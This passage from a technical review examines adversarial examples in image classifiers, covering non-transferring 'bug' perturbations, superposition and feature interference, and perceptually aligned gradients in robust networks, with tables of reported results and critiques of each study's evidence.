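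An ordinary targeted attack follows the gradient towards the target class, so it tends to pick up features of that class on the way. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, for example, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the image bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and gave the attack a second goal. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it minimises

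$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, on the true class. A perturbation that adds blue sky would lower the first term but raise the second.

Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a new ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The perturbation limits were 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and all the images came from CIFAR-10.

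| Norm | Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, true labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| $\ell_2$ | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| $\ell_2$ | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations hardly ever transferred to a new network, even though it differed from the attacked one only in its random initialization. A second network, trained on images with these perturbations, learned nothing about the true classes. Its accuracy was 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels.

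The fixed-target score does not rule out perturbations that are full of features of the visible class rather than the target class. The second term of the loss rewards any change that raises the ten networks' confidence in the visible class, so a cat labelled "deer" may carry extra cat features. Training on such images would push a new network further towards classifying cats as "deer".

Random targets mostly remove the loophole, because the class visible in the image is then unrelated to the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports results for both random and fixed targets. With random targets, Nakkiran's method lowered the second network's accuracy from 62.0% to 11.3%, barely above guessing. With fixed targets, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 7.8%.

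### A fragile boundary from wrong labels

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data have no fragile direction. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white or all black. Its 3,072 numbers are all 1 or all −1, plus random noise of at most 0.1 on each. 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses the average brightness recovers the colour under any $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.9.

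After training on 10,000 of these images, a ResNet-18 matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all of the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one epoch was still robust.

Some loss of robustness is unavoidable once a network memorises wrong labels. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 at each pixel, so if the network has learned to call one white image "black", every white image it calls "white" has the boundary within 0.2. The measured distance is 0.01, twenty times smaller, so most of the damage comes from the way the network memorises the wrong labels. Nakkiran suggests that fitting opposite labels on nearly identical images requires the network's scores to change very steeply. The pixel noise also matters, because without it all white images would be identical and the network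 couldn't tell the mislabelled ones apart.

Tanay and Griffin's unregularised SVM was a linear example of the same effect. Neither example shows that overfitting explains adversarial examples for photographs, and far fewer than one in ten of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong.

In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both constructions. They said they had meant to claim only that features cause some adversarial examples, and that fixing faults in networks therefore won't solve the problem. They also pointed out that the perturbations that didn't transfer were the same ones that networks learned nothing from, as they would expect if shared features explain transfer.

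Another part of their reply is less well supported. They argued that if PGD leaked only a few features, a network trained on fixed targets would rely mainly on the visible content, whereas theirs relied more on the perturbations. Nakkiran's PGD results show greater reliance on the perturbations for the $\ell_2$ attack (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for the $\ell_\infty$ attack (23.7% against 40.4%).

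### How often attacks find each kind

Nakkiran's success rates show that nearly every image has a non-transferring adversarial example within 8/255. They don't show how often an ordinary attack ends up at one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (published in January 2026) estimates this with a score. For each attacked network, the researchers trained four more from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities. The score of an adversarial example $x'$ made from $x$ is

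$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average JS between natural images of the two classes}},$$

where $\tilde f$ is the averaged output and JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. A score near 1 means that the four networks find the two images as different as a typical cat and a typical dog. Near 0, they hardly notice the change, and the researchers call the example an adversarial bug.

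Suppose the four networks give a typical cat image 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog", and a typical dog image the reverse. A perturbation that lowers "cat" from 95% to 90% scores about 0.10. One that lowers it to 75% scores 0.29, even though the four networks still classify the image as a cat. A cut-off of 0.10 is therefore strict, and many examples that don't transfer score above it.

Here are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step targeted PGD attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation, in the last two rows, is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

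| Training | $\ell_\infty$ limit | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
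| sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |

At 8/255, PGD on the standard network almost never ends at a bug, although Nakkiran found one within that distance for 98.6% of images. The two results are compatible because PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after it crosses the boundary, until its steps run out, and adding features of that class is evidently effective at lowering that loss. The table shows the kind of example an attack ends at, which may differ from the kind it reaches first.

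People who use minimal perturbations to study a network are using the ones most likely to reflect a quirk of that network alone. A change of 1/255 to every colour value has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.22, close to the average boundary distance of 0.17 to 0.18 that Garaev and colleagues measured for standard ResNets. At a length of 0.22, nearly two thirds of the successful attacks score as bugs.

The score may exaggerate this, since a small amount of a shared feature also changes the other four networks' outputs only slightly. The researchers' other measurement is more direct. They built perturbations using only the four networks' gradients and recorded how long these had to be to change the attacked network's answer. The average $\ell_2$ length was 0.38, about twice the boundary distance above, though the two figures come from different networks and attacks.

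Adversarial training raised the average length to 1.61. The researchers also credit it with "a striking resilience to adversarial bugs", which the table supports only in part. The standard network at 1/255 and the adversarially trained one at 8/255 both fail on somewhat more than a third of the images, so they make a fair comparison. The share of bugs falls from 64% to 37%, which is lower but hardly negligible at the customary limit. (On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the adversarially trained network's share at 8/255 was only 9.4%.)

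Sharpness-aware training had a more selective effect. At 1/255, bugs fooled the standard network on about 20% of images and the sharpness-aware network on about 5%. Examples above the cut-off fooled each network on about 10% to 15% of images. Perturbations built from the other networks' gradients still needed a length of 0.38. The training seems to have removed only the sharp irregularities of one network's boundary, although an earlier study had suggested that it teaches more robust features.

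Robust accuracy alone doesn't show which of these improvements a defence has made. A defence that removes bugs and one that makes a network rely on more robust features may both gain several points against a weak attack, but only the second should keep its gain as the perturbation limit grows. Reporting the shares alongside the accuracy would show which kind of improvement occurred.

The score also helps explain why networks trained on robustified images have poor robustness, a puzzle from the previous section. If bugs were the cause, most successful attacks on such a network should score below 0.10, but at 8/255 only 9.6% did. The researchers infer that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the robustified images still contain.

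Bugs are also fragile to small image changes. The researchers made adversarial examples at a perturbation limit of 16/255, then applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label in 95.1% of cases. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it in 3.9% and returned to the original class in 85.7%. The researchers nevertheless expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum, and the share of bugs depends heavily on the cut-off. For the adversarially trained network at 8/255, lowering the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share from 36.6% to 9.0%.

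### Superposition and interference

None of this explains what inside a network makes it respond to a meaningless pattern. One proposal starts from the view that networks store each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, whose coordinates are the outputs of the layer's units. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, so storing more features requires directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks in 2022 and suggested a link with adversarial examples.

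If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and unit direction $v_i$, the layer's activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The network reads feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which adds its activation times its overlap with $v_j$. Suppose feature $j$ is absent and ten other features are active at 0.6, each with an overlap of 0.2. They add $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, so the network computes a strong activation for feature $j$ even though it is absent.

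Natural inputs rarely cause this because they activate few features at a time. One such feature adds only 0.12, which the network can cancel by subtracting a constant, say 0.3, and setting negative results to zero. But an attacker who activates all ten at once gets a reading of $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$.

The attacker still has to change the input to activate the ten features. If each input coordinate drives one feature, activating all ten at 0.6 takes an $\ell_2$ change of $0.6\sqrt{10} \approx 1.9$, whereas raising feature $j$ itself by 1.2 takes a change of only 1.2. The smallest attack raises feature $j$ and the other ten together. The gradient of the reading has an entry of 1 for feature $j$ and 0.2 for each of the others, so its length is $\sqrt{1 + 10 \times 0.2^2} \approx 1.18$, and the smallest $\ell_2$ change that raises the reading by 1.2 is about 1.01.

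When $k$ features spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the gradient has length $\sqrt{k/m}$. Packing 100 features into 20 dimensions makes each reading 2.24 times as sensitive as without overlap. For a single layer to produce an eightfold difference in boundary distance, like the one between Garaev and colleagues' standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, it would need 64 features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the effect accumulates from layer to layer, in which case each layer would need far fewer features per dimension.

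### Causal tests in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition in small artificial networks that they trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and rebuild them. These networks store more features when features are rarely active, so the researchers varied how often each feature occurred. They then attacked the inputs with changes 10% as long as the average input and measured the error in the rebuilt features.

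Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped where the networks stored features in antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Activating one feature in a pair makes the reading of the other negative, and the network discards negative readings. Vulnerability therefore depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of superposition, because varying how often features occur changes the data as well as the network.

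The researchers also intervened in the other direction, using adversarial training. This lowered the number of features per dimension for the same data and, in one pair of networks they examined closely, halved the average interference.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a classification task in which they could recompute the true class after any change to the input. Each input holds several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the true class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a layer with $m$ dimensions. With $m = k$, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class.

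With fewer dimensions than classes, adversarial examples appeared. Accuracy under attacks of length 0.2 fell as follows:

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding explains the fall in accuracy along each row better than the number of classes does, though more classes also make the task harder. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

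Stevinson and colleagues rely more on another result. They derived the best attack direction from the overlaps between features, and PGD's perturbations matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the network is linear. Their formula is therefore the gradient of the difference between two logits, and an $\ell_2$ attack on a linear network should follow that gradient with or without superposition.

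Their more informative experiment measured how often attacks transferred between networks with different random starts. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Interference can therefore produce both the network-specific faults Nakkiran described and perturbations that fool almost every network.

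### Evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis varied robustness because nobody in these studies could vary superposition throughout a real image network and measure the effect on its robustness. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Sparse autoencoders are networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. The more robust the ResNet-18, the smaller the reconstruction error for a given number of active features.

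They interpret the smaller reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. A simpler explanation is that robust training discards fine detail, which could make activations easier to reconstruct regardless of how the remaining features overlap.

PGD examples also activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for natural images. This is consistent with the attack switching on many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on natural images may activate extra features for any unfamiliar input, and single-step adversarial examples activated only 128.

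*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) reports conflicting results with another measure. If $p_i$ is each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is $e^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Four equally active features give exactly 4, while one dominant feature and three faint ones give little more than 1. The amount of superposition is the number of effective features divided by the number of units.

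Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition causes vulnerability. In small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it reduced the number of features mainly when the task was hard for the network's size. The number fell by up to 60% with ten classes but rose with two, to as much as double. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many, yet the network became more robust.

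Bereska and colleagues' explanation may reconcile this with Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a hard task for a ResNet-18, so robust training should force the network to drop features, while the same architecture has spare capacity on CIFAR-10. However, the perturbation limits in training were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for all datasets. If these are $\ell_\infty$ limits, even the smallest is about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the result may not hold for robust networks trained with the usual limit.

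Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlap in one layer of a real classifier. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. They then used the overlaps between class directions to predict how a perturbation would move the logits of the eight classes not involved in the attack. The correlation between predicted and actual movement was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

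Much of this correlation is arithmetic. With two dimensions, an attack can move the activation only within a plane, and it has to move it towards the target class and away from the original one. The other eight logits must then change more or less as the overlaps dictate, whatever made the image easy to attack. Accuracy under attack, at a limit of 2/255, is a better test of the cause:

| Dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
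|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

The researchers use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with the number of dimensions, while accuracy under attack hardly improved. But the figures are also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause, because the network remained just as easy to fool after the overlap fell by four fifths. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment didn't change those layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

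### Why robust training might reduce superposition

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition.

To test this, Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy network with 100 features. Thirty strong features (multiplied by 6) stood for robust features, and 70 weak ones (multiplied by 0.2) stood for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. After standard training, it dropped none at the two highest levels.

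The set-up makes this outcome hard to avoid. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's, or about 1 when each feature is active 12% of the time. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack is several times the size needed to erase or fake one. The network was also trained to rebuild its input rather than predict a label, so "non-robust" here refers only to a feature's weakness, not its usefulness. Elimadi acknowledges that this only approximates Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

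Adversarial training also dropped more features in another experiment without strong and weak features. But Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range where this happened consistently, so the agreement among them isn't independent evidence.

If the account is right, it weakens part of the case that superposition causes adversarial examples. Robust networks would have less superposition because they had stopped using fragile features, and the loss of those features could explain the gain in robustness by itself. Gorton and Lewis's results from adversarial training, in toy networks and in ResNet-18, fit both explanations. Stevinson and colleagues' comparison of different numbers of dimensions can distinguish between them, but only for their artificial task.

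### A rival to the feature account, or its mechanism

The two accounts overlap because Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition of a feature also covers a model's reading of one feature that is distorted by interference from others. Such a reading can predict the label well on natural images, where few other features are active, but fail under attack. It is then a useful non-robust feature, like the one Goh built by contaminating a robust feature with noise, except that here the contamination comes from other features.

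According to Ilyas and colleagues, some patterns in the data are inherently fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how the network stores a pattern, so the same pattern can be robust in a network where it has its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

The fixed-target result is hard to explain by interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a second network can learn from the perturbations because they contain combinations of useful features. But if an attack produces "deer" by switching on ten unrelated features, learning to associate those ten with deer won't help a network recognize real deer, which don't have them. For the second network to reach 43.7% accuracy on natural images, the perturbations must contain patterns that real deer do have, and those patterns must be strong enough to outweigh the visible cat. Interference may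 make a network more sensitive to such patterns, but the patterns must come from the data.

Stevinson and colleagues' ring of classes would allow a direct test. The evidence for each class is strong and an attack changes it only slightly, so a second network trained on fixed targets would probably learn the shifted labels and fail on clean inputs. If so, training on these attacks would not help a network classify clean inputs, even though 98% of them transfer between networks. Nakkiran's method can't produce adversarial examples with both properties. The ensemble score would classify them as feature-based, since it attributes any change that affects other networks to the features of the data. A low score is good evidence that a fault is specific to one network, but a high score may only mean that several networks have the same fault.

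## Perceptually aligned gradients and the classifiers that have them

Researchers call a classifier's input gradients perceptually aligned if changing an image along them adds features that people recognise as belonging to the target class. Robust classifiers often have such gradients, whereas the changes that fool a standard classifier usually look like static to people. For example, following a robust classifier's gradient towards "zebra" adds stripes to an image of a horse, but following a standard classifier's gradient only makes the image grainier.

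Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described the effect in adversarially trained networks. When they displayed the gradient of the loss as an image, it looked like noise for standard networks but followed the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then ran PGD with limits far larger than those used in training (on CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ limit of 4.7 instead of 0.314). The robust networks' adversarial examples could often pass for images of another class, while those of standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. Tsipras and colleagues also saw this as evidence against gradient masking, since useless gradients would not lead to images of other classes.

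### The procedure step by step

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a targeted version to edit and generate images:

1. Choose a starting image, a target class, a step size and a limit on the total $\ell_2$ change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target class with respect to the image.
3. Move the image by one step in the direction that lowers this loss.
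4. If the total change is now longer than the limit, shrink it to the limit.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, without stopping at the decision boundary.

A search for a minimal perturbation ends where the classifier's answer changes, but this procedure continues far into the target class. The limits are many times those used in training:

| Task | Limit in training | Limit in synthesis | Steps | Step size |
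|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new images | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, new images | 3 | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| ImageNet, one class into another | 3 | 60 | 80 | 1 |
| Restricted ImageNet, one class into another | 3.5 | 300 | 500 | 1 |

The last limit hardly restricts anything. These images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so even an all-black and an all-white image are only $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ apart.

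Santurkar and colleagues generate each new image by starting with a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to the target class. The starting image therefore already has the class's typical colours and layout, which accounts for some of the realism of the result. Turning a photograph of one class into an image of another is a harder test because the photograph wasn't drawn from the target class's distribution.

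The results of following a gradient depend on what the classifier has learned. A network trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations to distinguish horses from zebras seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Following its gradient from a zebra towards "horse" did not produce a plausible horse. Aligned gradients can therefore expose a classifier's reliance on the background, which people can recognise as easily as stripes.

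### Which gradient to follow

The gradient of a single logit can be misleading. Add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit. The probability of class $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

because the factor $e^{h(x)}$ cancels. Every prediction and every probability stays the same, but the gradient of logit $i$ changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla h$. Since $h$ can be any smooth function, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that such gradients can be manipulated arbitrarily without changing the classifier.

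The report's first example had a logit difference of $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. Suppose the two logits are $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and 0. Adding $100x_1$ to both doesn't move the boundary, and the gradient of the logit difference is still (3, 4). But the gradient of the first logit changes from (3, 4) to (103, 4), which wrongly suggests that the classifier relies almost entirely on the first coordinate.

That gradient is safe because $h$ cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. At a smooth boundary point it is also perpendicular to the boundary, so it describes the surface itself. The gradient of the usual loss for class $y$ is safe for the same reason, since it is a weighted average of such differences,

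$$\nabla L = \sum_j p_j\,\nabla\,(f_j - f_y),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The pictures of Tsipras and colleagues and of Santurkar and colleagues come from loss gradients, so a shared function can't have produced them.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an altered version of a network trained on ImageNet. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original, but heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of a photograph instead of the football in it. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

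Adversarial training does not prevent this manipulation. The training attack follows the gradient of the loss, which does not change when the same function is added to every logit, so a robust classifier's single-logit gradients can be manipulated as easily as a standard one's. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator, on the grounds that its gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the training attack depends on them. This reasoning fails for single-logit gradients, but the choice may still be sensible because a robust classifier's loss gradients look better.

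### Judging alignment

Most studies judge alignment by eye. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, describe it as a qualitative trait with no quantitative measure, and point out that an image can resemble a class in countless ways. Viewers can tell visible patterns from noise, but they can't reliably rank two robust networks. Their judgment also depends on how the gradients are displayed. Tsipras and colleagues, for example, clipped extreme values before showing theirs. A gradient that traces a dog's edges may look meaningful even if it would trace the same edges for every target class, so repeatedly changing the image along the gradient is a stricter test than looking at the gradient once.

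The Inception Score, an automatic score for generated images, rewards images that another classifier labels confidently. This is a weakness when the images are in effect adversarial examples, as Santurkar and colleagues' are, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between classifiers. Their ImageNet images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. On a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4 (lower is better).

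Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared classifiers' gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the score $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a member of class $y$. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in AlexNet.

Their reference gradient is not quite the right one. By Bayes' rule,

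$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The left side is the gradient of an ideal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues used the first term on the right, which they acknowledge only approximates that gradient. This term also contains whatever would make the image more plausible regardless of class, so a gradient can score well by resembling natural images in general. LPIPS adds another uncertainty because its agreement with human judgement was established on photographs, not on pictures of gradients.

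Human judgements are the most direct evidence, but they are rare. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) asked people to classify images that had been changed as much as possible while a chosen unit in the network kept responding to them. People recognised images made with a robust ResNet-50 significantly more often than those made with a standard one. The search that produced the images doesn't use gradients, so this result supports the broader claim that robust networks respond to features people recognise, but only indirectly supports the claim that their gradients are perceptually aligned.

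### Randomised smoothing

If aligned gradients appeared only after adversarial training, they might be a side effect of training on PGD's perturbations. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, the source of the certificates for large networks described earlier, which makes a classifier robust without attacking it. If $f$ gives the original network's probabilities, the smoothed classifier is

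$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

The noise $\eta$ is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Moving the input slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the average can't change much. If the two highest averaged probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the answer stays the same under every $\ell_2$ change shorter than

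$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (0.84 + 1.28) \approx 0.53$. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, so in practice a program draws many noisy copies and the guarantee holds with high probability. A larger $\sigma$ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

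Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images and smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.5$. The noise has a length of about 194, nearly five times the limit of 40 they set on changes to the image. At each step they averaged the gradient of the target logit over 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images resembled the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network, but some lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. A standard network again produced grain. With $\sigma = 1$ the procedure tended to draw a single object, and with $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered parts of the object over the image.

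This is good evidence that PGD training isn't necessary, although the results were judged by eye. The averaging and the noisy training images could each have contributed to the result. Kaur and colleagues also followed the average of single logits rather than the loss of the smoothed classifier, because this gave more convincing pictures. In principle, their pictures could therefore contain the gradient of a function shared by all the logits.

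### Training with very small perturbations

A classifier needs only a little robustness to have aligned gradients. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with several $\ell_\infty$ limits and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack:

| Limit in training | Accuracy without attack | Under attack at 4/255 | Under attack at 8/255 |
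|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Judged by eye, the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the content of the image. Attacking these networks with a limit of 32/255 turned a cat into a dog and a frog into a deer. The network trained at 1/255 lost no accuracy on ordinary images and has almost no robustness at the customary limit of 8/255. But it is still far more robust than the standard network, with 34.33% accuracy at 4/255, so the experiment doesn't fully separate alignment from robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) uses the same effect to generate images. Its classifier, trained with small perturbations, is only "quasi-robust" but keeps a high accuracy.

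More robustness doesn't always bring more alignment. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, with smoothing, and with a penalty on gradient length. As they increased the strength of each method, the gradients' similarity to the diffusion model's score rose, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. They explain this in terms of robustness on and off the data manifold. Aggarwal and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they used heatmaps to locate birds in photographs. A standard network located 60.4% of the birds, the network trained with the smallest perturbation limit located 77.9%, and the one trained with the largest located 69.9%.

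### Newer networks

Scale and varied training data don't seem to be enough to ensure that people can recognise the images a network scores most highly. Salvatore and colleagues reported in March 2026 that when they searched for images CLIP would match to captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", every match they found looked like noise to people. As noted earlier, such images may be little more than the search's starting noise, so this is a weaker test than starting from a photograph and following the gradient a long way.

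Researchers still use adversarially trained networks when they need aligned gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that, across many defences and training methods, attempts to reconstruct recognisable faces from a classifier's training set generally succeed more often when the classifier is more robust.

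### Training for alignment

Ganz and colleagues asked the converse question, whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust. They trained networks on unperturbed images only and added a second term to the usual loss $L_{CE}$:

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big].$$

For each of the $C$ classes, the bracket is zero when the gradient of the logit $f_t$ points in the same direction as a target gradient $g(x,t)$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of these terms. Nobody knows the correct target gradients, so the researchers tried four substitutes. The first three have the form $g(x,t) = r_t - x$, which points from the image $x$ towards a representative $r_t$ of class $t$.

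- **One image:** $r_t$ is a single arbitrary training image of the class.
- **Class mean:** $r_t$ is the average of all training images of the class.
- **Nearest neighbour:** $r_t$ is the image of the class closest to $x$, chosen from a limited sample.
- **Score-based:** a diffusion model supplies both terms on the right side of Bayes' rule above, and $g$ is their difference.

The score-based method has to work on noisy images. The researchers chose a medium noise level because the two terms are almost identical when there is too little noise, and their difference has little to do with the image when there is too much.

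They confirmed by eye that the trained networks had aligned gradients and then attacked them with AutoAttack. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
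| Score-based | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

One of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The pattern also held on three other datasets. The table below gives robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks:

| Dataset | Standard | Class mean | Score-based | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ |
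|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL (10 classes, 96 by 96 pixels) | 0.00% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 46.04% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.00% | 19.94% | 29.25% | 30.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 2.37% | 19.21% | 25.21% | not reported |

STL has only 5,000 training images, and adversarial training needs a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more aligned and the network more robust. The experiments therefore establish that this training objective produces robustness without adversarial examples, but not that resemblance to human perception is the reason.

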